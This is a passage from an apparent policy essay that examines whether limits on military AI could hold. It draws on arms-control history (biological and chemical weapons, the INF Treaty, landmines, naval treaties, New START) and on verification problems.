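*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), assesses the proposal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it objects that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and that the threat might not deter at all, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would to sabotage and so may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, steer it towards less risky methods and reveal its intentions. Their answer supports using the threat to slow a determined rival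 more than to deter one, though they also believe that in practice no state would continue despite such resistance.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that AI systems might improve one another within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the process at months to years and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence relies on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preventive sabotage needs neither. But a victim that cannot identify its attacker may still blame the wrong state.

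They also argue that many of these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. This is partly right, since governments could sabotage each other's projects anyway, but announcing the threat could make such attacks more predictable or more acceptable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also emphasise resilience, which would make a state less afraid of a rival's lead by lowering what Jervis calls the cost of being exploited.

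MAIM would restrain only a small part of military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues aim it at enormous projects to build superintelligence, and they also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command. Sabotage might delay the training of a new model in a large data centre, but it would do little about a model already installed on thousands of military computers.

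## Weapons that states gave up after adopting them

States have several times destroyed or withdrawn weapons that their forces had already built, stored and planned to use, either by agreement or by their own choice. These cases are a better test of whether adoption is permanent than the Pentagon's change of AI supplier, because the states gave up the weapon itself.

### What makes a limit likely to hold

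Lamberth and Scharre explain the success or failure of arms control by whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness". A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians along with soldiers, or could upset the political order or set off a war. Feasibility depends on whether states can define clearly what is forbidden, comply even in the confusion of war, and see that others comply, and on how many states have to take part.

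In their 2022 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Lamberth and Scharre rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon. Their main example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons do far more harm, yet states have banned chemical weapons almost everywhere and kept nuclear ones, because nothing else gives a government the same power over its enemies.

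In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, surveyed attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. He identified six properties of a weapon that affect whether states accept limits on it. States resist limits on a weapon that is effective, especially if it reaches enemies who were previously out of reach. They also resist if they have deployed it widely, if it threatens to overturn the existing military order, or if army doctors can treat its wounds by their usual methods. Public notoriety makes a limit easier to achieve. Novelty can help or hinder regulation, since states have accepted early limits on some new weapons and refused them on others.

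Watts is more cautious about the effect of deployment than people who cite the rule often are. He found that widely deployed weapons resist prohibition, often for a long time, but are "by no means prohibition proof". States have also accepted rules on how to use such weapons more readily than outright bans. He concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's own characteristics.

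Both accounts explain past outcomes, so they can easily become circular. If a government gives up a weapon, a historian can always conclude that the weapon wasn't worth much. A fairer test is how much the government had invested in the weapon before giving it up. For each case below, it helps to know how deeply armed forces had integrated the weapon, what replaced it, how other states checked compliance, and how long the restraint lasted.

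### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

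The biological weapons were ready, but American war plans did not depend on them. Nixon described their effects as unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable, and he had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack on the United States. He also kept the related weapons that his forces valued more. His formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* in the U.S. State Department's records, let existing chemical stockpiles remain overseas. It also exempted herbicides and riot-control agents, which American forces were then using in Vietnam.

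The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, turned this decision into a general ban. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a paper submitted to the US House of Representatives, describes how American and Soviet negotiators dropped a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from an earlier British draft. At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme at its peak employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes.

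The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to carry out inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors eventually exposed the Soviet weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the convention's failure to detect it as a warning about agreements that rely on states to report on themselves. Russian officials admitted to the programme for a few years under President Boris Yeltsin, then resumed denying that it had ever existed. In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists notice of the main scholarly history, the historians say they still cannot establish why Moscow wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack with them.

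People usually cite this episode as proof that unverified bans fail, and Soviet cheating supports that view. But the American response is evidence against the premise that no state will give up a weapon while a rival might keep it. Nixon gave up biological weapons first, and the United States did not rebuild its arsenal even after it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated on an enormous scale. It could show this restraint because its nuclear forces protected it either way. Jervis's point about vulnerability applies here, since a country with no other deterrent would have run a much greater risk.

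### Chemical weapons

Armed forces had relied on chemical weapons for longer. Before Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, they declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They therefore kept gas to retaliate with, and the policy seems to have worked. CNAS notes that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. The US Army kept chemical shells in West Germany until 1990, when it shipped out about 100,000 of them.

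The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, required members to destroy their chemical weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Russia finished destroying about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW then announced that its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes.

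The convention had set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, and the United States finished 11 years after the later date. It still intended to destroy its weapons, but the Army had to build special plants to burn or neutralise old munitions without poisoning people nearby, and several communities fought the plans. Removing a physical weapon can take decades even after everyone has agreed to give it up.

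The large military powers replaced gas with nuclear weapons for deterrence and increasingly accurate conventional weapons for the battlefield. Protective suits and masks also reduced what an enemy could gain from a chemical attack. States without these alternatives were less willing to give up gas. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces carried out further chemical attacks. Wasil and colleagues recount that the other members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

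A state may also hold chemical weapons it hasn't declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. An assassination takes only a tiny amount of nerve agent, not the tonnes, shells and trained crews that an army needs. The convention has largely removed the means of large-scale chemical warfare, but it hasn't ended every use of chemicals as weapons.

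### Intermediate-range missiles

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles that both had recently spent a great deal to deploy. Since the 1970s, the Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to station American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The first American missiles arrived in 1983, despite some of the largest protests in post-war Europe. One type, the Pershing II, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes of launch.

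The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. According to the US State Department, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors visited bases and destruction sites, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, after which each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

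The treaty had several of the advantages that Lamberth and Scharre look for. It needed only two parties, it applied in peacetime, and because the permitted number was zero, a single missile was enough to prove a violation. Both sides also kept substitutes in their intercontinental missiles and in missiles of similar range on ships, submarines and aircraft. They could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and the United States turned some Pershing II warheads into bombs.

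In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China, which was building up missiles of the same kind. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched version of a naval cruise missile at a range the treaty had forbidden. The treaty had been in force for 31 years, but if the American accusation is right, Russia complied for only about the first 20.

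That quick test also shows how easily the United States could have broken out of the treaty. It had kept the naval missile throughout, so it could have returned to a ground-launched version at almost any time, and the Soviet Union knew this when it signed. The treaty still had value, because both sides went without the missiles for years, preferring the bargain to the weapons.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

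President George H. W. Bush moved to cut US tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield, without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

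These weapons were deeply embedded in NATO's strategy. Since the 1950s the alliance had planned to use them if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means, and artillery crews trained to fire them. The United States pledged to withdraw about 1,300 shells and 850 missile warheads on land and about 500 weapons at sea. In July 1992 Bush reported that the withdrawals were complete. In about nine months, the Army had lost a nuclear role it had held for almost forty years.

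These nuclear weapons had lost their military role before the two governments gave them up. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that NATO expected to fight, dissolved in July 1991, and the war against Iraq that year had shown what accurate conventional weapons could do. The United States also kept some aircraft-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe. Soviet leaders had a different reason to act. After the failed coup of August 1991, they and the US government feared that warheads scattered across a disintegrating country might fall into the wrong hands.

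Neither side could check the other's promises. The Soviet Union never said how many tactical warheads it had, and outside estimates range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. American officials have complained since at least 2004 that Russia has not kept all its pledges, and in recent years they have estimated that it has between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads left. Even if Russia kept weapons it had promised to destroy, the reduction was one of the largest in nuclear history. But neither country has given up tactical nuclear weapons for good. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing some in Belarus, and since 2018 the United States has planned a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

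### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six complete bombs and was working on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990, and technicians melted down the uranium cores. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

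Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to verify South Africa's nuclear disarmament after it had happened. They compared production records with the remaining uranium, visited the old facilities and interviewed staff. They found no sign that South Africa had hidden any weapons or bomb material, although the government had destroyed much of the technical documentation. This kind of check works only if the state wants to convince the inspectors.

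South Africa's nuclear bombs had never been part of ordinary military planning. Its leaders kept them secret and planned to reveal them in stages during a crisis, hoping to draw Western governments in on their side. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the apartheid government was about to negotiate a handover of power. Many historians suspect that it also did not want a successor led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. South Africa did not replace them, and no government since has tried to rebuild them, although the country still has much of the uranium, under IAEA inspection.

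### Whether limits must come before adoption

The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is the standard example of a limit agreed before states adopted the weapon. States agreed to it in October 1995 as a protocol to the UN's convention on inhumane conventional weapons. Watts notes that no state had yet deployed such a weapon or used one in combat, although the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development, most of them apparently meant to disable optical equipment. The negotiators left those programmes alone by forbidding only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and they set no limit on power or any other technical feature. Lamberth and Scharre think this is a good way to regulate a new technology, because everyone can understand a ban on a purpose even when nobody can predict the technical details.

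The table compares the blinding lasers with the weapons that states had already adopted.

| Weapon | How embedded | What took its place | How others checked | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Ready, but not central to war plans | Nuclear deterrence | No inspections | Since 1969 |
| Chemical weapons | Large stocks for retaliation | Conventional and nuclear forces | Inspectors watched destruction | Since 1997, with violations |
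| INF missiles | Deployed on both sides in Europe | Missiles at sea and in the air | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | 1988 to 2019, with a reported violation |
| US tactical nuclear weapons | Central to NATO plans | Bombs and precision weapons | No inspections | Since 1991, for the types withdrawn |
| South African bombs | Secret deterrent, never deployed | Nothing | IAEA, afterwards | Since 1990 |
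| Blinding lasers | Not deployed | Dazzlers | No inspections | Since 1995 |

A weapon is easier to limit before armies adopt it. The laser ban needed no destruction plants, left no stockpiles to dispute and forced no army to rewrite its plans. But states can also limit weapons they have already adopted. Armies had adopted every other weapon in the table before it was limited, and in three of the five cases they had thousands of them.

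Acting early also doesn't guarantee success. At a conference in 1899, before any major army had large stocks of gas, states banned projectiles that spread it. Germany got around the wording at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters. The delegates in 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, and Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia failed to ratify the renewal. He writes that even the laser ban took sustained effort.

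Timing is also hard to separate from military value. Armies may leave a weapon undeployed because they see little use for it, in which case they would probably have accepted a ban at any time. Watts acknowledges this and calls the link between non-deployment and successful regulation "tenuous". The blinding laser was new and had a ready substitute, so we can't tell from its ban whether the newness or the substitute mattered more.

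### Whether states give up only what they do not need

A sceptic could argue that these cases prove very little because states give up only weapons that they value little or can replace. Watts comes close to this view, suggesting that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may owe as much to the weapons' poor performance as to the suffering they cause. CNAS concedes that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but calls it an oversimplification to say that no weapon of military value can be banned.

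The American renunciation of biological weapons fits the sceptic's view well, as does the Soviet violation, since the government that wanted the weapons kept them. The blinding laser fits too. South Africa's case fits only if one looks at 1990. Ten years earlier its leaders valued the bomb enough to build it in secret under international sanctions. By 1990 the threats that had made it seem necessary had largely gone. A weapon's value depends on the political situation, so a state that can't do without a weapon today may be able to later.

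Chemical weapons only partly support the idea that states give up weapons they no longer need. The great powers could do without them, while Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons and faced enemies who could not retaliate with chemical weapons, found them useful. The American withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons also fits the idea, since the United States had good substitutes and no longer expected the war those weapons were built for. Russia's withdrawal fits less well. Its conventional forces were deteriorating, which should have made battlefield nuclear weapons more valuable, yet it withdrew thousands of them because it feared losing control of them. It then kept the ones it thought it still needed.

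The INF Treaty is the best evidence against the sceptic, because both sides gave up missiles they considered useful. Moscow agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington to get rid of the Pershing IIs. NATO gave up missiles that had been politically very difficult to deploy, in exchange for the removal of the SS-20s. Both sides still had missiles at sea and in the air, as the sceptic can fairly point out, but these were not full substitutes. Few of them matched the Pershing II's combination of speed and accuracy, which was why the Soviet leadership had worried so much about that missile.

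The treaty also runs counter to the usual argument about timing. Moscow had little reason to give up the SS-20 until NATO decided to deploy missiles that it could offer in exchange. Adoption can therefore make a limit possible when each side fears the other's weapon more than it values its own. Reaching an agreement this way is expensive, and it fails if the other side decides to keep building.

The objection that states keep the weapons they adopt holds only in a narrower form. A state rarely gives up a weapon that it still needs, cannot replace and would get nothing for giving up. None of the five cases of adopted weapons clearly contradicts this. But any of these conditions can change, through a new technology, the end of a conflict, a bargain with a rival or a fear of accidents.

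### What carries over to AI

The cases show that a military use of AI does not become permanent just because it is part of a state's strategy. NATO had built plans, training and careers around nuclear artillery, yet the Army gave it up within a year once it no longer served a purpose. A force that now depends on AI software to find 1,000 targets a day might stop using it if commanders no longer expected to fight that kind of war, or if countermeasures made the software unreliable. Switching off the software would also be far quicker than destroying nerve gas.

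Proving that an army had withdrawn an AI model would be much harder. Inspectors could count SS-20s and watch workers crush or burn them, and the destroyed missiles could not be restored. But an army could delete a targeting model in front of inspectors and reinstall it after they left, a weakness that Lamberth and Scharre see in periodic inspections of software. The INF Treaty eliminated the missiles but let both sides keep the warheads. A treaty on AI weapons might offer a partial solution by likewise limiting the drones but not the software. It would not cover analysis or planning software, which has no special vehicle to destroy.

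AI also differs from these weapons in its importance to the civilian economy. Destroying missiles, nuclear shells and germ stocks left ordinary businesses almost untouched. Chemical weapons are the closest parallel to AI, since factories use some of the same ingredients to make plastics, pesticides and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention let that industry continue under inspection, so a ban can work alongside a large civilian industry. But a shell filled with sarin has no civilian use, which leaves little room for dispute once inspectors find one. A language model that summarises intercepted messages may be identical to one that summarises insurance claims, so a limit would have to cover what the army does with the model while civilians continued to use it.

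AI also does badly on several of Watts's criteria. Ukraine's drones have made autonomy look more effective, and armies are deploying AI widely. Autonomous drones kill with ordinary explosives, which cause wounds that army surgeons already know how to treat, so opponents can't point to a new kind of injury, as opponents of blinding lasers could. Watts applied his criteria to these weapons in *Autonomous weapons* (2016) and concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a meaningful treaty in the near future, mainly because they were still unsure how effective the weapons would be. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, places AI weapons between chemical weapons, where strong institutions and a taboo support the ban, and expanding bullets, where weak enforcement has left the rule fragile.

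The prospects for governing military AI therefore depend on what could replace it in each use. Ukraine has no good substitute for drones that keep working when jammed. A state that kept AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would lose much less, because people already make that decision and no government has had to rebuild its forces around a machine that makes it.

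## Arms limits that broke down or were abandoned

A limit on military AI would have to last, and many earlier arms limits did not. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) attributes the treaty collapses of the past decade to rivalry between great powers, suspected cheating and new strategic weapons. Older limits also failed because the rules did not suit the weapon, or because someone broke them by mistake. Some of these causes are more likely than others to undermine limits on military AI.

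### Rules that misjudged the technology

The delegates who banned gas projectiles in 1899 expected gas to be delivered in artillery shells, so their declaration did not cover the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres in April 1915. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider the attack technically allowable, though the 1907 Hague rules also banned poison. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the 1899 declaration had banned.

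A tighter rule might not have stopped Germany from using gas. Nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and Lamberth and Scharre write that Germany tried it in the hope of winning. French experiments with tear gas grenades may have encouraged Germany.

The rules for submarines failed because crews could not follow them safely. A warship had to warn a merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. A large surface ship could do this, but a submarine had little room for prisoners, and once it surfaced even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it. Germany tried to comply at first. Britain armed its merchant ships and disguised some warships as merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It cut back the campaign after American protests, then resumed it in full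 in 1917. States still reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Negotiators have also worried too much about a weapon. The 1899 Hague conference banned expanding bullets, but many police forces now prefer them because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander.

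Military AI is very exposed to this kind of failure because models change within months, while treaties take years to negotiate. A ban on weapons that attack without human approval could fail as the gas rule did, if an army let one officer approve a hundred targets with a single click. It could also fail as the submarine rules did, if an army sincerely promised that a person would approve every shot but jamming then cut the link to its drones, as it does in Ukraine. Negotiators can reduce the first danger by banning a purpose instead of a technical feature, as they did with blinding lasers. Reducing the second would require them to ask whether troops could obey the rule under attack.

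Lamberth and Scharre also find that states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A complete ban on military AI is out of reach, so most limits on it would allow some uses, and states have kept limits of that kind less well.

### An accident and its reprisals

Britain and Germany stopped holding back from bombing each other's cities after German crews hit central London by mistake on 24 August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Lamberth and Scharre say that Hitler had shown restraint until then because he feared retaliation, not out of respect for the law. On 7 September Germany began the Blitz, a bombing campaign that had killed more than 40,000 British civilians by the following May.

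The restraint was already weak. Germany had bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and since May British aircraft had been attacking industrial targets in German towns, often missing them in the dark. The restraint might have collapsed that autumn even without the accident. Still, neither government had decided to end it when the bombs fell on London. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules are hard to maintain when forces can easily break them by accident.

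AI could give armed forces many more chances to break a rule by mistake. Suppose that each attack has a probability p of doing so. The probability of at least one violation in n attacks is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of a violation per target, is one in 10,000 and a force strikes 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace Montgomery estimated for the Iran war, the chance of at least one violation is about 10 percent on the first day and 95 percent within 30 days. The error rate is invented, and software may well make fewer mistakes than tired people do. But software that halved the error rate would still cause more violations if it let the force attack three times as often.

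Copies of one model share its faults, so a hundred drones could make the same mistake on the same night, and they would look as if they had been ordered to do it. The government responsible could say that its software had failed, but its enemy would have little reason to believe it.

Accidents are much less likely to violate limits on what states build in peacetime than rules on how they fight. For example, a stray drone could violate a ban on attacking cities without affecting a cap on the number of drones. States could agree in advance to ask for an explanation of an apparent wartime violation before they retaliate, though a government under bombardment may not wait for one.

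### A changed threat

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland and Poland, which both ratified the treaty in 2012, destroyed about a million each. Members must report openly on the destruction of their stocks, though the treaty does not require formal inspections.

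Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of Russia's neighbours to reconsider the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which made mines look more useful to any country that might have to defend a long border. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed flexibility and freedom of choice. On 1 April Finland's government said it planned to leave too, citing the long-term danger from Russia.

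Each country had to give six months' notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat from Russia did not make withdrawal unavoidable.

None of the five decided to leave because another member had cheated. The country they feared most had never joined, and their restraint had not led it to show any. The treaty's exit clause also gave them a reason to leave early. A member that is at war when its notice runs out remains a member until the war ends, so a state that expects to need mines has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

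A limit on battlefield AI would face the same problem if a major military power stayed outside it. Leaving would also be easier, because an army can reinstall stored targeting software, whereas Finland has to buy or make new mines. A six-month notice period gives little protection against a state that can secretly prepare its forces before giving notice. AI in nuclear launch decisions is harder to judge. A growing threat makes a launch on a false alarm more dangerous, but a government that fears a surprise attack may also want to respond faster than people can.

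One withdrawal from an arms treaty may make others more likely. Lamberth and Scharre think the success of the landmine campaign probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025 and the landmine treaty nine months later.

### A preference for freedom of action

Governments sometimes leave an agreement because they think they can do better without it. In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. According to CNAS, a primary motive was to avoid an expensive naval race. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, then competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A 1930 treaty signed in London capped the cruisers of the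 three largest navies.

Many Japanese officers resented the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set a lower limit for Japan's fleet than for those of Britain and the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the 35,000 tons that the treaty had allowed.

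The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis each might be tempted to strike first. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended sites, later one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never taken effect. Péczeli notes that Putin has since repeatedly demanded binding limits on missile defence before any talks on further nuclear cuts.

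New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the main limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

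New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year after it expired. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected that the treaty ignored Russia's large stock of tactical nuclear weapons and wanted a new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

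### What has followed New START

Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a wider treaty, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with China for the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). But in August a source in the Russian foreign ministry said that no talks on the subject were under way, according to Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026).

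Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that negotiators were discussing restrictions on AI in nuclear command. The text the leaders agreed, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it sets no limits and does not mention AI.

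China gave one small sign of movement. It has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, make deep cuts. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement at the summit left out this condition. Trump said China had asked what he would give in return for a halt and had suggested a cut of 2,000 American weapons.

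Both sides could expand their nuclear arsenals quickly. The United States could put more warheads on its land-based missiles, make dozens of B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again and load more missiles onto its submarines, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* cites analysts who think each country could add hundreds of warheads within a few years. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States began adding them first.

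### How exposed AI is to a change of mind

A government that expects to lead in AI has the same reason to avoid limits as Japan had in 1934 and the United States had in 2001. The leader could also change more often than in naval power, since an advantage in AI may last only months. The ABM Treaty and New START were helped by having only two parties, but dozens of countries are developing military AI. The United States already considers a nuclear agreement with Russia alone inadequate because of China.

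Péczeli thinks AI is mostly unsuited to formal treaties, because it has so many civilian uses, states cannot verify limits on it and governments lack the will to agree on them. She recommends informal commitments, which states can negotiate quickly and revise as the technology changes, but concedes that these are less durable because states can easily reverse or ignore them. Lamberth and Scharre think legal status makes little difference, since states show restraint mainly because they fear that rivals will respond in kind. The record of withdrawals supports them, since binding treaties did not stop Japan in 1934, the United States in 2001 or Finland in 2025 from deciding to leave. But the treaties did require these governments to announce their departure in advance. Russia can drop its present moratorium at any time, and a state could drop an informal promise about AI just as easily.

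New START also limited launchers in storage, so that neither side could quickly deploy extra ones. A similar rule for AI would be hard to write, because a stored model is just a file and takes up almost no physical space. A government would be less likely to abandon a limit that required it to give up little, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, whatever form the promise took.

### What restraint is worth if it ends

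Limits on what states could possess in peacetime lasted far longer than rules about how to fight.

| Limit | How long it held | Warning before it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, First World War | Almost nine months of war | None |
| Submarine rules, First World War | About six months of war | Two weeks |
| City bombing, Britain and Germany | Almost a year of war | None |
| Battleships | Almost 15 years | Two years |
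| Missile defences | Almost 30 years | Six months |
| New START | 15 years | Fixed end date |
| Landmines, the five states that left | About 13 to 22 years | Six months |

The comparison is slightly biased against the wartime rules, because states at war have much stronger reasons to break a limit. The table also omits wartime restraint that lasted, such as Germany's decision in the Second World War not to use gas against enemies who could retaliate with gas.

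CNAS argues that even partly successful agreements are valuable if they make war less likely or less cruel. The naval treaties prevented a battleship race between their signatories for more than a decade. The mines that Finland and Poland destroyed will never injure anyone, even if both countries now buy new ones. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, credits New START and each side's modernisation plans with significant reductions in nuclear forces over 15 years. Each country also planned its new weapons assuming that the other would stay within the treaty's limits. Without those limits, the federation expects both to plan for the worst. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) adds that the information exchanged under the treaty helped prevent misunderstandings.

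Temporary restraint can also leave a state worse off. Finland gave up a million mines that its army might now want, while Russia kept its own. If Russia had attacked before Finland could replace them, more Finns might have died because of the treaty. Some limits last only because no state badly wants the weapon, so the agreement itself changes little. This is less true of the naval treaties, because the signatories had been building battleships at great expense until they agreed to stop.

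The value of a temporary limit on AI would depend on what states did with the time. Five years without autonomous attacks on cities would spare the people those attacks would have killed. Keeping AI out of some part of nuclear command for the same period would give engineers time to find out how it fails. But if one state honored the limit while its rival prepared in secret, the honest state could end up in more danger than if it had never signed.

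The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though Trump said in Shenzhen that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them" (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The United States and Russia can now start adding to that stock again. States have abandoned limits as well as cut arsenals, but they sometimes restore a limit after it lapses. When the first START treaty ended in 2009, its inspections ended too. For more than a year, only a treaty with much weaker monitoring limited the two countries' arsenals, until New START restored inspections in 2011.

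## Whether compliance could be checked

When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, soft covers hid the warheads' shape, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were built. A limit on military AI would need a similar arrangement that lets a state prove its compliance without revealing much else. The argument for irreversibility assumes that no such arrangement exists, so no state can tell whether a rival has given up military AI or stayed within a limit on it.

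### Why states refuse inspections

Most states would save money by limiting their weapons together, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect its weapons. But inspections can reveal more than the rival needs to check compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

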